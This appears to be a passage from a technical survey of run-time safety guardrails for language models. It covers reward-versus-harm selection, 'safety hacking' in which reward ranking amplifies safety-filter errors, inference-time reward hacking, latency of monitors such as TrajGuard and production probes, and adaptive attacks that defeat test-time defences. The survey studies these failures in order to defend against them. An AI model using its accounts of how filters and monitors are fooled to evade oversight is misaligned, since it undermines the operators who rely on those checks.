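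| Candidate | Reward $r$ | Cost $c$ | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 1.5 | **2.0** | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Second | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | **1.2** | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | **1.8** |

Best-of-N returns the first candidate when harm has a weight of 0, the second when the weight is 1 and the third when it is 3. The choice changes at weights of about 0.46 and 1.57.

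### Finding the price

Raising $\lambda$ shifts weight away from high-cost responses, so the average cost under $\pi_\lambda$ never rises. Binary search can therefore find the smallest $\lambda$ that meets the budget. If the average cost is already within budget at $\lambda = 0$, the search stops there. Otherwise it tries the midpoint of the allowed range, keeps the lower half if the average cost is within budget and the upper half if it isn't, and repeats.

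Chittepu and colleagues calibrated $\lambda$ on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. Changing $\lambda$ only reweights these responses, so they could search for its value without generating more. They repeated the calibration on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting values in case the calibration prompts differed from those in real use.

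They also prove that the estimated weight on the safety score approaches the correct value as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, but the error bound grows exponentially with the range of the combined score divided by $\beta$. If the score runs from −5 to 5 and $\beta$ is 1, the bound is far too loose to be useful with 20 responses per prompt.

The next table gives their results for a small Llama model choosing among 20 responses.

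| Harm budget τ | Calibrated price λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No price is high enough | – |

Tightening the harm limit from −4.00 to −4.50 multiplies the penalty weight on harm by 29 but lowers the average harm score by only 0.39. At a weight of 17, the reward hardly affects the choice, and the guardrail picks the least harmful candidate almost every time. Any further reduction in harm is limited by the responses the model generates.

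The average cost is somewhat below the budget in most rows, possibly because $\lambda$ was chosen cautiously or because the method differs from the theory. The formula for $\pi_\lambda$ only makes high-scoring responses more likely, while Best-of-N always picks the highest-scoring one, so a value of $\lambda$ that suits one is approximately right for the other. Chittepu and colleagues advise using at least as many candidates at run time as in calibration, because the calibrated $\lambda$ is too high for a smaller number.

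Chittepu and colleagues scored responses with a separate pair of reward and cost models. By these scores, Best-of-N with the calibrated safety weight balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best among the run-time methods they tested, though a fine-tuned model did better. The token-level methods were less helpful than the unmodified model. But when GPT-4o-mini rated the same responses, its scores for Best-of-N barely changed with the safety weight. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini treating helpfulness and harmlessness as nearly the same quality, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the separate models. That is plausible, because a loss of helpfulness could then cancel a gain in harmlessness. The evidence for the calibrated weight therefore rests on one pair of learned scorers.

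### Why the budget limits only the average

LARA starts from a problem that constrains $\mathbb{E}[c]$, the average of $c$ over prompts and responses, so harmless responses can offset a harmful one. Because the selection score weighs harm against helpfulness, a harmful candidate can also be chosen if it is helpful enough. If all 20 candidates are harmful, Best-of-N still returns one of them.

The budget has no absolute meaning. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons that record which of two responses is more harmful, not whether either is acceptable. They set the budget at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen because the two models started from different average costs.

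In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) criticize comparison-trained cost models for a related reason. If one harmless response is slightly riskier than another, training on the comparison raises its cost and can move it into the unsafe range. In one example, a user asks how a character in a book could realistically pick a lock, and the response is that this takes a lockpick, so one should call a locksmith. The cost model from *Safe RLHF* gave that response an unsafe score of 0.80. Their model, trained on safe and unsafe labels, gave it 0.05.

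They also charge only for cost above the limit $d$. Applied to one response at a time, their penalty gives the score

$$r - \lambda \max(0,\; c - d).$$

With $d = 0$ and $\lambda = 3$, this score selects the second candidate in the earlier example, while LARA selects the third. The score gives no credit for being safer than necessary, so the guardrail is less likely to return refusals. But for any finite $\lambda$, a harmful response can still be selected if it is helpful enough. Only a filter rules that out, and it relies on a learned score.

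### How more search can select harmful responses

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* that filtering responses for safety and then ranking them can be less safe than filtering alone, and that generating more candidates can make it even less safe. They use the term "safety hacking" for when the guardrail returns a harmful response that passed the safety filter.

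First, the filter mistakenly accepts a few harmful responses, which Wachi and colleagues call contamination. The reward model then ranks the accepted responses. If it tends to give its highest scores to the harmful ones, it will pick them more often than random selection would, which is called amplification.

To see how large the effect can be, choose any reward level $t$. A harmful response is certain to win if at least one accepted harmful response scores above $t$ and no accepted safe one does. Let $a$ be the probability that a single sample is safe, accepted and above $t$, and let $b$ be the same probability for a harmful sample. With $N$ independent samples, the chance of returning a harmful response is then at least

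$$(1-a)^N - (1-a-b)^N.$$

The first term is the chance that no safe response scores above $t$. The second removes the cases in which no harmful response does either.

Suppose that each sample has a 1% chance of being an accepted harmful response that outscores every safe one. Then $a = 0$ and $b = 0.01$, and the bound becomes $1 - 0.99^N$, which is 1% for one sample, 63% for 100 and over 99% for 500. Even if one safe response in a thousand also scores above $t$, so that $a$ is no longer zero, the bound for 100 samples is 57%.

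A more accurate filter only raises the number of samples needed to reach the same risk. If the filter's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, a guardrail that draws 1,000 samples again has a 63% chance of drawing at least one that the filter misjudges. A filter's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the safety of a system that uses it to search through many responses.

The number of harmful responses matters less than how high the reward model scores the top one. In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39% of responses were safe and accepted, 1% were harmful and accepted, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The harmful responses had a true reward of 0.2, against 0.8 for the safe ones, but the reward model's scores were five times as erratic on them. Of the responses the guardrail returned, 2.3% were harmful with one sample and 99.96% with 8,192 samples. When the researchers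 made the reward model equally reliable on safe and harmful responses, harmful selections fell to zero by 32 samples.

### The experiment with language models

Wachi and colleagues then used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to generate 256 responses to each of 714 harmful test prompts from HarmBench and two similar collections. They kept the responses that Llama Guard 3 8B gave a safety score of at least 0.95 (higher is safer). They ranked these with Beaver, the helpfulness reward model from *Safe RLHF*, and separately with Skywork, a newer reward model. The HarmBench classifier labeled the selected responses as harmful or not.

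A harmful response can be selected either because the filter accepted no safe candidate or because it accepted one but the reward model ranked a harmful candidate higher. The table shows the two cases separately, as percentages.

| Filter and reward model | Responses per prompt | Harmful selections | No safe candidate | Harmful ranked above safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 1 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 0 |
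| Llama Guard, Beaver | 256 | 13.4 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 256 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 1 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 256 | 14.8 | 1.0 | 13.8 |

More sampling nearly always produced at least one safe candidate that the filter accepted. Ranking the candidates with Beaver more than cancelled this benefit, but ranking them with Skywork did not, although the candidates and the filter's decisions were the same. Beaver learned only from judgements of helpfulness, and in that narrow sense a working answer to a harmful request is more helpful than a refusal. Keeping helpfulness and harm in separate models makes it easier to set a harm limit, but it probably also makes the filter's mistakes more dangerous.

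The percentages exclude runs in which the filter rejected every candidate, which are common with one response and rare with 256. Llama Guard accepted 83% of responses to a separate set of validation prompts. If it accepted a similar share here, about 7.5% of all single-response runs ended in a harmful response. Across all runs, the improvement with Skywork would then be smaller than the reported fall from 9.1% to 6.8%, and the deterioration with Beaver would be larger than the reported one.

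### Limiting departure from the reference model

One remedy is to stop the ranking from concentrating on a few top-scoring responses. Let $\kappa$ be the share of harmful responses among those the filter accepts. A guardrail that chose among them at random would return a harmful one with probability $\kappa$. For any other way of choosing, Wachi and colleagues prove that

$$\big|\,P(\text{harmful}) - \kappa\,\big| \le \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)},$$

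where $C$ measures how far the selection departs from the reference model's accepted responses. It equals 1 for a random choice and grows as the selection concentrates on fewer responses. If $\kappa$ is 2% and $C$ is 2, the chance of a harmful selection is at most 16%, however many samples the guardrail draws.

Their method, constrained pessimistic sampling, keeps $C$ below a fixed limit. It caps extreme rewards, then draws at random from the accepted candidates, giving higher-scoring ones better odds. In the simulation, between 1.5% and 2.4% of its selections were harmful at every sample size. With a much weaker limit, the harmful share reached 15% at 8,192 samples.

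The bound can't reduce the risk to zero, because even at $C = 1$ the risk is $\kappa$. The method uses no information about which accepted responses are harmful, so it can't remove the harmful ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly concludes that optimizing less aggressively does not repair an unreliable score.

The bound also keeps the result near $\kappa$ when the ranking would have improved on it. Skywork tended to give its highest scores to safe responses, and with 256 candidates the limited method returned harmful responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain selection. An operator who was sure of having a reward model like Skywork would do better without the limit. But a good result with 256 candidates doesn't guarantee one with 10,000, because the very highest scores may be ordered differently.

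All of this theory assumes independent samples that the guardrail filters once and then ranks. It doesn't cover beam search, tree search or repeated revision, in which earlier scores influence what the model writes next, so it doesn't apply to InferenceGuard, Saffron-1 or TSA. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such methods could amplify a filter's errors more strongly because they repeatedly steer towards high scores, but they haven't tested this.

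### When extra search starts to hurt

The same kind of failure can occur with a single score and no filter. When a guardrail uses an imperfect score to choose the best of many responses, it tends to pick one that the score overrates. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's worth. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines inference-time reward hacking as the point beyond which more search still raises the proxy score but lowers the true reward.

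The analysis ranks responses from worst to best by proxy score and gives each a percentile $u$ from 0 to 1. Best-of-N returns a response at percentile $u$ with density $N u^{N-1}$, so increasing $N$ shifts the choice towards the top of the ranking. Whether this improves the response depends on how true quality changes with the proxy score at each end of the ranking.

| True quality near the bottom of the ranking | True quality near the top | Effect of more search |
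|---|---|---|
| Rises with the proxy | Rises | Improves the result throughout |
| Rises | Falls | Improves it, then harms it |
| Falls | Rises | Harms it, then improves it |
| Falls | Falls | Harms it from the start |

Reward hacking is the second row. It requires a proxy that is informative about ordinary responses and misleading about the highest-scoring ones.

Khalaf and colleagues state that, for any bounded true reward, expected quality has at most one turning point as the number of samples grows, but this is too general. Suppose that true quality is 1 for responses between the 50th and 98th percentiles of the safety score and above the 99.98th, and 0 for all others. Expected quality is then 0.48 with one sample, 0.87 with five, 0.06 with 200 and 0.98 with 20,000, so it turns twice. At most one turning point is guaranteed if true quality changes direction no more than once as the score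 rises. That may often be true, but an operator would have to check.

### Tuning the amount of search

If there is one peak, the obvious remedy is to stop there. HedgeTune, the algorithm of Khalaf and colleagues, takes a sample of responses with both proxy scores and true rewards, and looks for the $N$ at which the expected true reward stops rising:

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1 + N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0,$$

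where $r_t(u)$ is the true reward at percentile $u$. For example, let $r_t(u) = u - 0.4u^{10}$, which rises until about the 86th percentile and then declines. The expected true reward is 0.46 with one sample, 0.71 with eight and 0.63 with 100. The equation gives $N = 8$.

HedgeTune can also tune two softer versions of Best-of-N. Soft Best-of-N picks a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores, and HedgeTune sets how strongly the odds favour high scores. Best-of-Poisson varies the number of samples at random around a chosen average. In one simulation, the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 responses. Tuned Soft Best-of-N gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary Best-of-N once there were around 50 samples. In a second test, with small reward models trained on noisy labels, tuning again avoided the decline in true reward. Where a proxy was misleading throughout,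 the best setting was to ignore it and return a random sample.

The main difficulty is getting the true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a one-time calibration with a stronger judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use, so the accuracy of that judge or model limits the result. For safety, the labels also have to cover the high-scoring responses that are likely to be selected. With $N = 256$, the average winner is in the top 0.4% of proxy scores, and a random sample of a thousand labelled responses would contain only about four from that range, so an operator would need to deliberately label many high-scoring responses.

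Some theory supports tuning $N$ instead of adopting a more complicated method. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that Best-of-N with the right $N$ is optimal for win rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen response beats one from the reference model. They also give a variant whose performance doesn't decay as $N$ grows. But win rate is a questionable goal for a guardrail, because a slightly worse response and a dangerous one count as the same loss.

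### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Another remedy lowers the score of individual responses that the reward model is likely to misjudge. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that limits on overall departure from the reference model are too conservative, since they hold back unusual responses whether or not the reward model is wrong about them. Their method ranks responses by

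$$\hat{r}(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y),$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the learned reward (high means good) and $\alpha$ measures how unfamiliar the response is. To compute $\alpha$, they train a small network on typical responses to predict the reward model's hidden states. Its predictions are good for responses like those in its training data and poor for others, so the size of its error serves as $\alpha$.

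The tests used reasoning problems, where the true reward is whether the answer is correct. On GSM8K, accuracy with the plain reward model peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks that the small network had not trained on, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with the plain reward model and from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response did better still, with 22.1% accuracy at 512 samples.

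These results may not carry over to safety, because a harmful response can be familiar. In the experiment by Wachi and colleagues, 9.1% of the responses that passed the filter on the first attempt were harmful, so harmful text was part of the model's typical output on those prompts. A network trained on that output would predict the harmful text well, so the penalty would be small.

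## Latency and computing cost

More search can make responses safer, but the operator has to pay for the extra computation and the user may have to wait longer. Computation can increase without adding much delay. For example, sampling 32 responses in parallel takes about as long as sampling one, but uses 32 times as much computation.

### Cost formulas

Let $L$ be the length of a response in tokens, $g$ the computing time to generate one token and $s$ the computing time for one safety-score call. The table gives a rough computing time for each of the four kinds of method. The last column assumes that the operator has enough processors to run all independent drafts and score calls at once.

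| What the guardrail changes | Total computation | Shortest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt embeddings | $(R(N+1)+1)(Lg+s)$ | $(R+1)(Lg+s)$ |
| Hidden states | $L(g+s)+nc$ | $L(g+s)+nc$ |
| Next token | $bL(g+ks)$ | $L(g+s)$ |
| Choice of complete response | $N(Lg+s)$ | $Lg+s$ |

The first row describes TSA with $R$ rounds of $N$ trials. Each round takes $N+1$ drafts, and one more draft confirms that the search has succeeded, so a single round with eight trials takes ten drafts. In the second row, $n$ is the number of tokens at which the guardrail corrects the hidden state, and $c$ is the computation each correction takes. In the third, the search keeps $b$ partial responses and scores $k$ candidate tokens for each. Saffron-1 removes the factor $k$ by scoring every candidate in one call.

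Parallel processing does little to speed up hidden-state corrections, because each one has to finish before the model can move on to the next token. It helps TSA more because, as Saglam and Kalogerias point out, the nine drafts in a round are independent, so the model can write them as one batch. But then every prompt requires nine drafts, even if the first was harmless. Checking the first draft before generating the rest avoids this waste, but in a one-round search the user then waits for three drafts in a row instead of two. Best-of-N with ten samples generates as many drafts as that search, but the user waits for only one.

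The formulas leave out the computation needed to process the prompt. This is small for Best-of-N, because all the drafts share a prompt that the model can process once and store. TSA alters the prompt for nearly every draft, so the model must reprocess it each time. The harmful WildJailbreak prompts are about as long as TSA's drafts, so processing them roughly doubles the computation. In a long conversation, processing the prompt could take far more computation than generating the drafts.

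Parallel drafts also take up processors, so on a busy service, generating nine drafts for one user makes everyone else wait longer.

### Which methods can stream

Chatbots usually stream their responses, showing each word as the model produces it. A guardrail that scores finished drafts can't do this, because it might reject a draft the user has already started reading. At 20 milliseconds per token, a 500-token response takes ten seconds to write, so with Best-of-N or TSA the screen stays blank for at least ten seconds, even if the first draft is harmless. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about ordinary filters that check complete responses.

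Because TSA scores only the first 128 tokens, an operator could shorten the wait by withholding those and streaming the rest unchecked.

Steering and methods that reweight or remove individual tokens can stream their output normally. Methods that search over partial responses can stream with some delay. A guardrail that picks the best of several short blocks can release each block once it has chosen it, but beam search can release only the opening words that all its surviving candidates share. Streaming has a safety drawback, because a guardrail can't take back text that the user has already seen.

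### Timings for Test-Time Safety Alignment

Saglam and Kalogerias timed TSA on two Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics cards. The table gives the average time for harmful WildJailbreak prompts that entered the search.

| Model | Total time (s) | Time without moderation calls (s) | Moderation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.1 | 10.2 | 16% |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.3 | 25.4 | 10% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 12.2 | 10.5 | 14% |
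| Phi-3.5-mini (4B) | 12.4 | 9.8 | 21% |
| Gemma 3-1B | 21.1 | 13.7 | 35% |

Generating the drafts takes most of Llama's 12.2 seconds, and even a moderation classifier that took no time would cut the total only to 10.5. The paper's measurements therefore don't support its claim that the moderation service is "the binding constraint", or its suggestion to replace the service with a local classifier. Moderation matters more for Gemma, a small model that writes quickly and needs more rounds of search. Shorter drafts or faster hardware would help the other models more.

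Most prompts avoid the search. Saglam and Kalogerias say that only 218 of the 2,000 harmful prompts triggered it on Llama, which brings the average over all prompts down to

$$12.2 \times \frac{218}{2{,}000} \approx 1.3 \text{ seconds},$$

before the cost of the first check, which applies to every prompt.

That average may be too low. The moderation service also flagged exactly 218 responses, so 218 may be the number of flagged responses rather than the number of searches. In that case the search ran more than 218 times, because TSA's threshold of 0.1 is stricter than the service's own and a draft can trigger the search without being flagged. For example, none of GPT-OSS's responses to the harmless WildJailbreak prompts were flagged, but some scored above 0.1 and went through a search that took 8 seconds on average. However, every prompt in the harmful set was an attack, and ordinary users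 would presumably trigger the search much less often.

An average is also a poor guide to any one user's wait, because most users would wait only for the first check and a few would wait 12 seconds or more. Some of those few would have sent harmless prompts. On Llama, harmless prompts that triggered the search took 12.6 seconds, slightly longer than the harmful ones.

### Timings for SaP and BarrierSteer

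Tran and colleagues timed their own method, BarrierSteer, and its closest rival, SaP, on Qwen2-1.5B, generating one response at a time on one Nvidia H200 processor. The middle column covers only tokens that trigger a correction. The last column is the total time to generate responses to a set of undisguised harmful requests from HarmBench.

| Method | Time per corrected token (ms) | Total generation time (s) |
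|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 35.27 |
| SaP, 100 gradient steps | 190.67 | 102.05 |
| SaP, 1 gradient step | 139.97 | – |
| BarrierSteer, separate barriers | 33.77 | – |
| BarrierSteer, merged barriers | 2.40 | 39.44 |

BarrierSteer's correction is 79 times as fast as SaP's, but generation as a whole is only 2.6 times as fast, because most of the work of generating a response is the same under both methods and many tokens need no correction. SaP nearly triples the total generation time, while BarrierSteer increases it by 12%.

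Tran and colleagues attribute SaP's slowness to the optimization problem it solves at each unsafe token, but cutting the search from 100 gradient steps to one saves only about a quarter of the time. Each step takes roughly half a millisecond, so about 139 of the 191 milliseconds don't depend on the number of steps. The paper doesn't identify what takes up this time. If the cause is inefficient code, a better implementation could be much faster, though the gradient steps would still take about 50 milliseconds.

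Merging the barriers matters more for BarrierSteer's speed than making them smaller. Solving for four separate barriers takes 14 times as long as using one merged barrier. Making the barrier networks 30 times as large, from 0.8 million to 23.6 million parameters, less than doubles the time for a merged correction, from 1.28 to 2.40 milliseconds.

The 12% figure could change considerably in real use. Ordinary conversations should need fewer corrections than harmful requests. The total times also depend on the length of the responses each method produces, since Tran and colleagues capped response length but did not fix it, and a short refusal takes less time than a full answer. A commercial service generates many responses together, one token at a time, so a slow correction to one could delay the rest of the batch.

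### Running the costly step only when needed

An operator can reduce the average cost by letting a cheap monitor decide when to run an expensive step. If the monitor costs $m$ per query and passes on a share $q$ of queries to a step that costs $C$, the average cost is

$$m + qC.$$

TSA already works this way, with its first moderation check as the monitor, and BarrierSteer checks every token but corrects only those that violate a barrier. Both methods decide whether to search using the same score that the search improves. The monitor can instead be a separate system that uses much less compute.

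TrajGuard, a system by Liu and colleagues, monitors a model's hidden states during generation. Liu and colleagues first record the hidden states that benign and malicious instructions produce, and find the centre of each group at eight of the model's layers. During generation, TrajGuard measures whether the current state is closer to the malicious centre or the benign one, and smooths the result over the last eight tokens and across layers to get a risk score. If the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and the same language model, given a different instruction, judges the prompt and the text so far. TrajGuard stops the response if the verdict is "unsafe", or resets the risk score to zero and resumes generation if it is "safe".

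TrajGuard ends a bad response without looking for a better one, so it isn't a per-query safety optimizer. But its judge is the kind of compute-heavy step that an optimizer would replace or follow. Liu and colleagues found that on Vicuna-7B the judge ran 0.06 times per query for ordinary instructions and 0.47 times for XSTest's safe prompts, which resemble unsafe ones. A conventional guard model runs once per query.

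They also tested each stage without the other on harmless prompts, with responses of up to 128 tokens.

| Version | Added false alarms | Added time per response (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 18.4% | 0.8 |
| Judge alone, every 40 tokens | 1.0% | 750.2 |
| Monitor and judge | 1.0% | 189.9 |

The monitor alone adds very little overhead but raises far too many false alarms. When the judge can overrule it, false alarms fall to the judge's own level, and the process takes a quarter of the time of regular judging. Liu and colleagues also give a headline figure of 5.2 milliseconds per token, which is hard to reconcile with the 189.9 milliseconds per response. The two agree only if the average response was about 37 tokens long, and the paper doesn't report the average length.

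TrajGuard stopped the response within about 18 to 33 tokens for most of the 12 attacks tested, but took 86 tokens for DeepInception, which hides a request inside nested stories. If the response were streamed, the user would already have seen those tokens.

*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applies staging within the monitor. Its probe starts with a linear calculation and adds more complex terms only while the result is uncertain. This often matched the full probe's accuracy while using, on average, only slightly more parameters than a linear probe.

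### What laboratories run in production

Anthropic's two-stage filter, which Cunningham and colleagues built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, works similarly. The first stage is a probe, which passed about 5.5% of traffic in the month-long trial to the second stage, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The filter then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's, and blocks the rest of the response if the result is a flag.

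An earlier published version of Anthropic's classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23%. Cunningham and colleagues report the compute their newer systems use relative to their own implementation of that generation, which they set at 100.

| System | Relative cost | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and response together | 150 | 0.038% |
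| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the previous generation still added about 23% to the model's own computation, the newest system would add less than 1%, but the paper doesn't give this figure.

Staging accounts for only part of the fall from 150 to 27.8. An updated second-stage classifier alone cut compute by a factor of three, and adding a first stage cut it by a further factor of about 1.8. Because the small classifier read all the traffic, it used 77% of the total compute despite being a third of the size of the larger one. Its compute per query is the $m$ in the formula, which applies to every query however rarely the second stage runs. Replacing the small classifier with a probe nearly eliminated that compute and reduced the system's total by a factor of eight. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a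 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

Google DeepMind reports similar savings in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Its probes cost over 10,000 times less than a language model classifier. A combined system, in which the probe classifies clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest, cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a lower error rate, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. These probes read only the prompt, so they can finish before the response begins and don't interfere with streaming. Google has deployed probes of this kind in Gemini. The paper says a high score can trigger a "misuse mitigation" but doesn't specify what that is.

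Neither laboratory's paper describes a deployed per-query safety optimizer. Cunningham and colleagues list feeding classifier signals into the model's sampling as future work, so the system they describe evidently didn't do this in January 2026. These two papers can't show whether any company runs such an optimizer elsewhere.

A single round of TSA needs nine drafts beyond the first. Running it only on the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's system flags would add about 0.45% to the number of drafts the service generates, so the extra computation alone wouldn't rule out run-time optimization. Running it on everything the probe passes on would add about 50%, which is much harder to justify.

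Timing would be a bigger problem, because Anthropic's classifiers raise a flag while the response is streaming, when the user may already have read the opening of a draft that TSA would replace. A steering method such as BarrierSteer fits more easily after such a monitor because it changes only the text not yet generated.

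## Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of the attack success rates so far come from static attacks. A real attacker can try something else when one attempt fails, and an adaptive attack does this with knowledge of the defence. Tran and colleagues found that, at BarrierSteer's lowest strength on Qwen2-1.5B, static attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time and adaptive attacks 56.8%.

### What an attacker may know

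A static test simulates an attacker who knows nothing about the guardrail and can only send prompts that have worked elsewhere. An attacker who sees the final output can revise a prompt after each refusal. One who also sees the safety score can search much faster, because they can tell whether a revision helped even if the model still refuses. An attacker who has the whole system, including the model's weights, can run it privately as often as needed and compute gradients through it.

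In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) use similar levels and assume at each one that the attacker has plenty of computing power. They follow the usual practice in computer security, which also assumes that the attacker knows the design, so that a test measures the defence itself. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver, but not if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in 24 hours.

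Attackers can often get an optimizer's score more easily than its operator might hope. TSA's score comes from a moderation service that other developers can also query, and Saffron-1 learned its scores from Llama Guard, which Meta has released. TSA's search on Llama takes about 12 seconds, so a long wait also suggests to an attacker that the first draft scored above the threshold.

### Nine defences for image classifiers

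Researchers met these problems earlier with image classifiers. An attacker can change an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier gives the wrong label. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y),$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the classifier and $L$ the classifier's error. The change $\delta$ may not alter any pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. A weak attack misses the worst $\delta$, so it makes robust accuracy look higher than it is.

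Some defences adjust each image, or the classifier's internal activations, at test time, much as a per-query safety optimizer adjusts a prompt or a hidden state. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine of them on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They assumed that the attacker had full access to the defence and, in all but one case, could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. All nine defences were less robust than their original papers had reported. With the defences, inference took 2 to 518 times as long as with the underlying classifier alone.

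Three of the nine show the range of outcomes. Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP) adds noise to an image, then removes it with a generative model. AID-Purifier changes each image to lower the score from a network trained to tell attacked images from clean ones. The anti-adversary method changes the image to raise the classifier's confidence in the label it already predicts. The table gives their robust accuracy in per cent.

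| Defence | Reported | Re-tested | Underlying classifier alone | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |
| AID-Purifier | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |

Five of the defences started from a classifier that was already robust. None made it more robust, and four reduced its robustness by 1.0 to 5.5 points. Three of those losses are two points or less, on samples of around 1,000 images, so they are better evidence that the defences didn't help than that they did harm. The other four defences started from classifiers with little or no robustness and added some. ADP raised robustness substantially, from zero to 33.7%, but the most robust unmodified classifier in the study reached 66.6% without any search.

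AID-Purifier is the method most similar to a per-query safety optimizer, since it searches for an input that a learned score rates as clean. When Croce and colleagues attacked the classifier alone and then gave the resulting images to the full defence, robust accuracy appeared to rise from 49.3% to 56.0%. When they attacked the classifier and purifier together, it fell to 43.8%.

### How a search loop can defeat the test

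The standard attacks on image classifiers use gradients to find the pixel changes that would do the most damage. If the defence runs its own optimization first, the attack has to trace the effect of each pixel through every step of that optimization. Some steps have no useful derivative, and over many steps the gradient can shrink towards zero or grow uncontrollably. The attack then stalls and the evaluator records a success for the defence, although harmful changes to the image still exist and another method may find them.

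The clearest case is the anti-adversary method, which raises the classifier's confidence in its own label. This can't change the label, so in principle the method can't correct mistakes, but it does flatten the scores that many attacks follow. Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the final label, with 10,000 queries per image, and measured 66.6% accuracy under attack both with and without the defence.

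Chen, Li and Zhang proposed another defence, which corrects a classifier's activations layer by layer, as SaP and BarrierSteer correct hidden states. They argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because the gradients were too hard to calculate. In a reproduction by Croce and colleagues, the defence kept 34.5% robust accuracy against attacks on the underlying classifier, but only 5.6% against an attack that used an approximate gradient.

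Sometimes the testing software caused the error. AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, returns the original image whenever an attack fails. Evaluators who ran it on a robust classifier and then tested a defence on the images it returned were therefore using mostly unaltered images. For one defence, this made robust accuracy appear to rise from 53.9% to 60.9%. Testing on the altered images from the failed attacks instead gave 52.2%.

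*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) set out general guidelines for such tests, and Croce and colleagues add advice for defences that optimize. They recommend starting with attacks that work on the underlying model, then using attacks that need only scores or labels to check that the defence improves on that model at all. Next, the evaluator should attack the complete defence with gradients, approximating any that the optimization loop obstructs and averaging over any randomness. Finally, the evaluator should write an attack for the particular defence. If this attack does no better than a generic one, it is probably flawed.

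Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) propose a later defence that needs no run-time loop. In *Robust Feature Inference*, they work out in advance which of a classifier's features are hardest to disturb and restrict its last layer to those. This adds nothing to inference time, and they report consistent gains under adaptive attack.

### What carries over to language models

These methods also make gradients hard for an attacker to use. SaP runs up to 100 gradient steps at each unsafe token, and TSA moves its embeddings according to the scores of randomly perturbed drafts. An ordinary gradient attack could easily fail against either one without the guardrail being any safer. Comparing each defence with its underlying model is useful here too, because it shows whether the search adds any protection.

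The limit $\epsilon$ doesn't carry over to language models. An attacker can write a prompt of any length on any subject, so there is no fixed set of changes to search and no agreed definition of the worst one. *Position* (2025) argues that problems with language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than problems with small changes to pixels. A harmful response is also harder to recognize than a wrong label, and requires a judge. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool automated judges, and they checked all of their own attacks by hand.

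Automated attacks are also weaker on text than on images, where simple gradient methods break most defences. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on text unreliable. On a subset of their tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a public competition collectively succeeded every time. Surviving an automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a text guardrail than for an image classifier.

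A guardrail has an advantage over an image classifier because it can always fall back on a refusal, while the classifier has to recover the correct label. So the image results are a reason to distrust weak tests of a search, but they don't show that searching for a safe response must fail.

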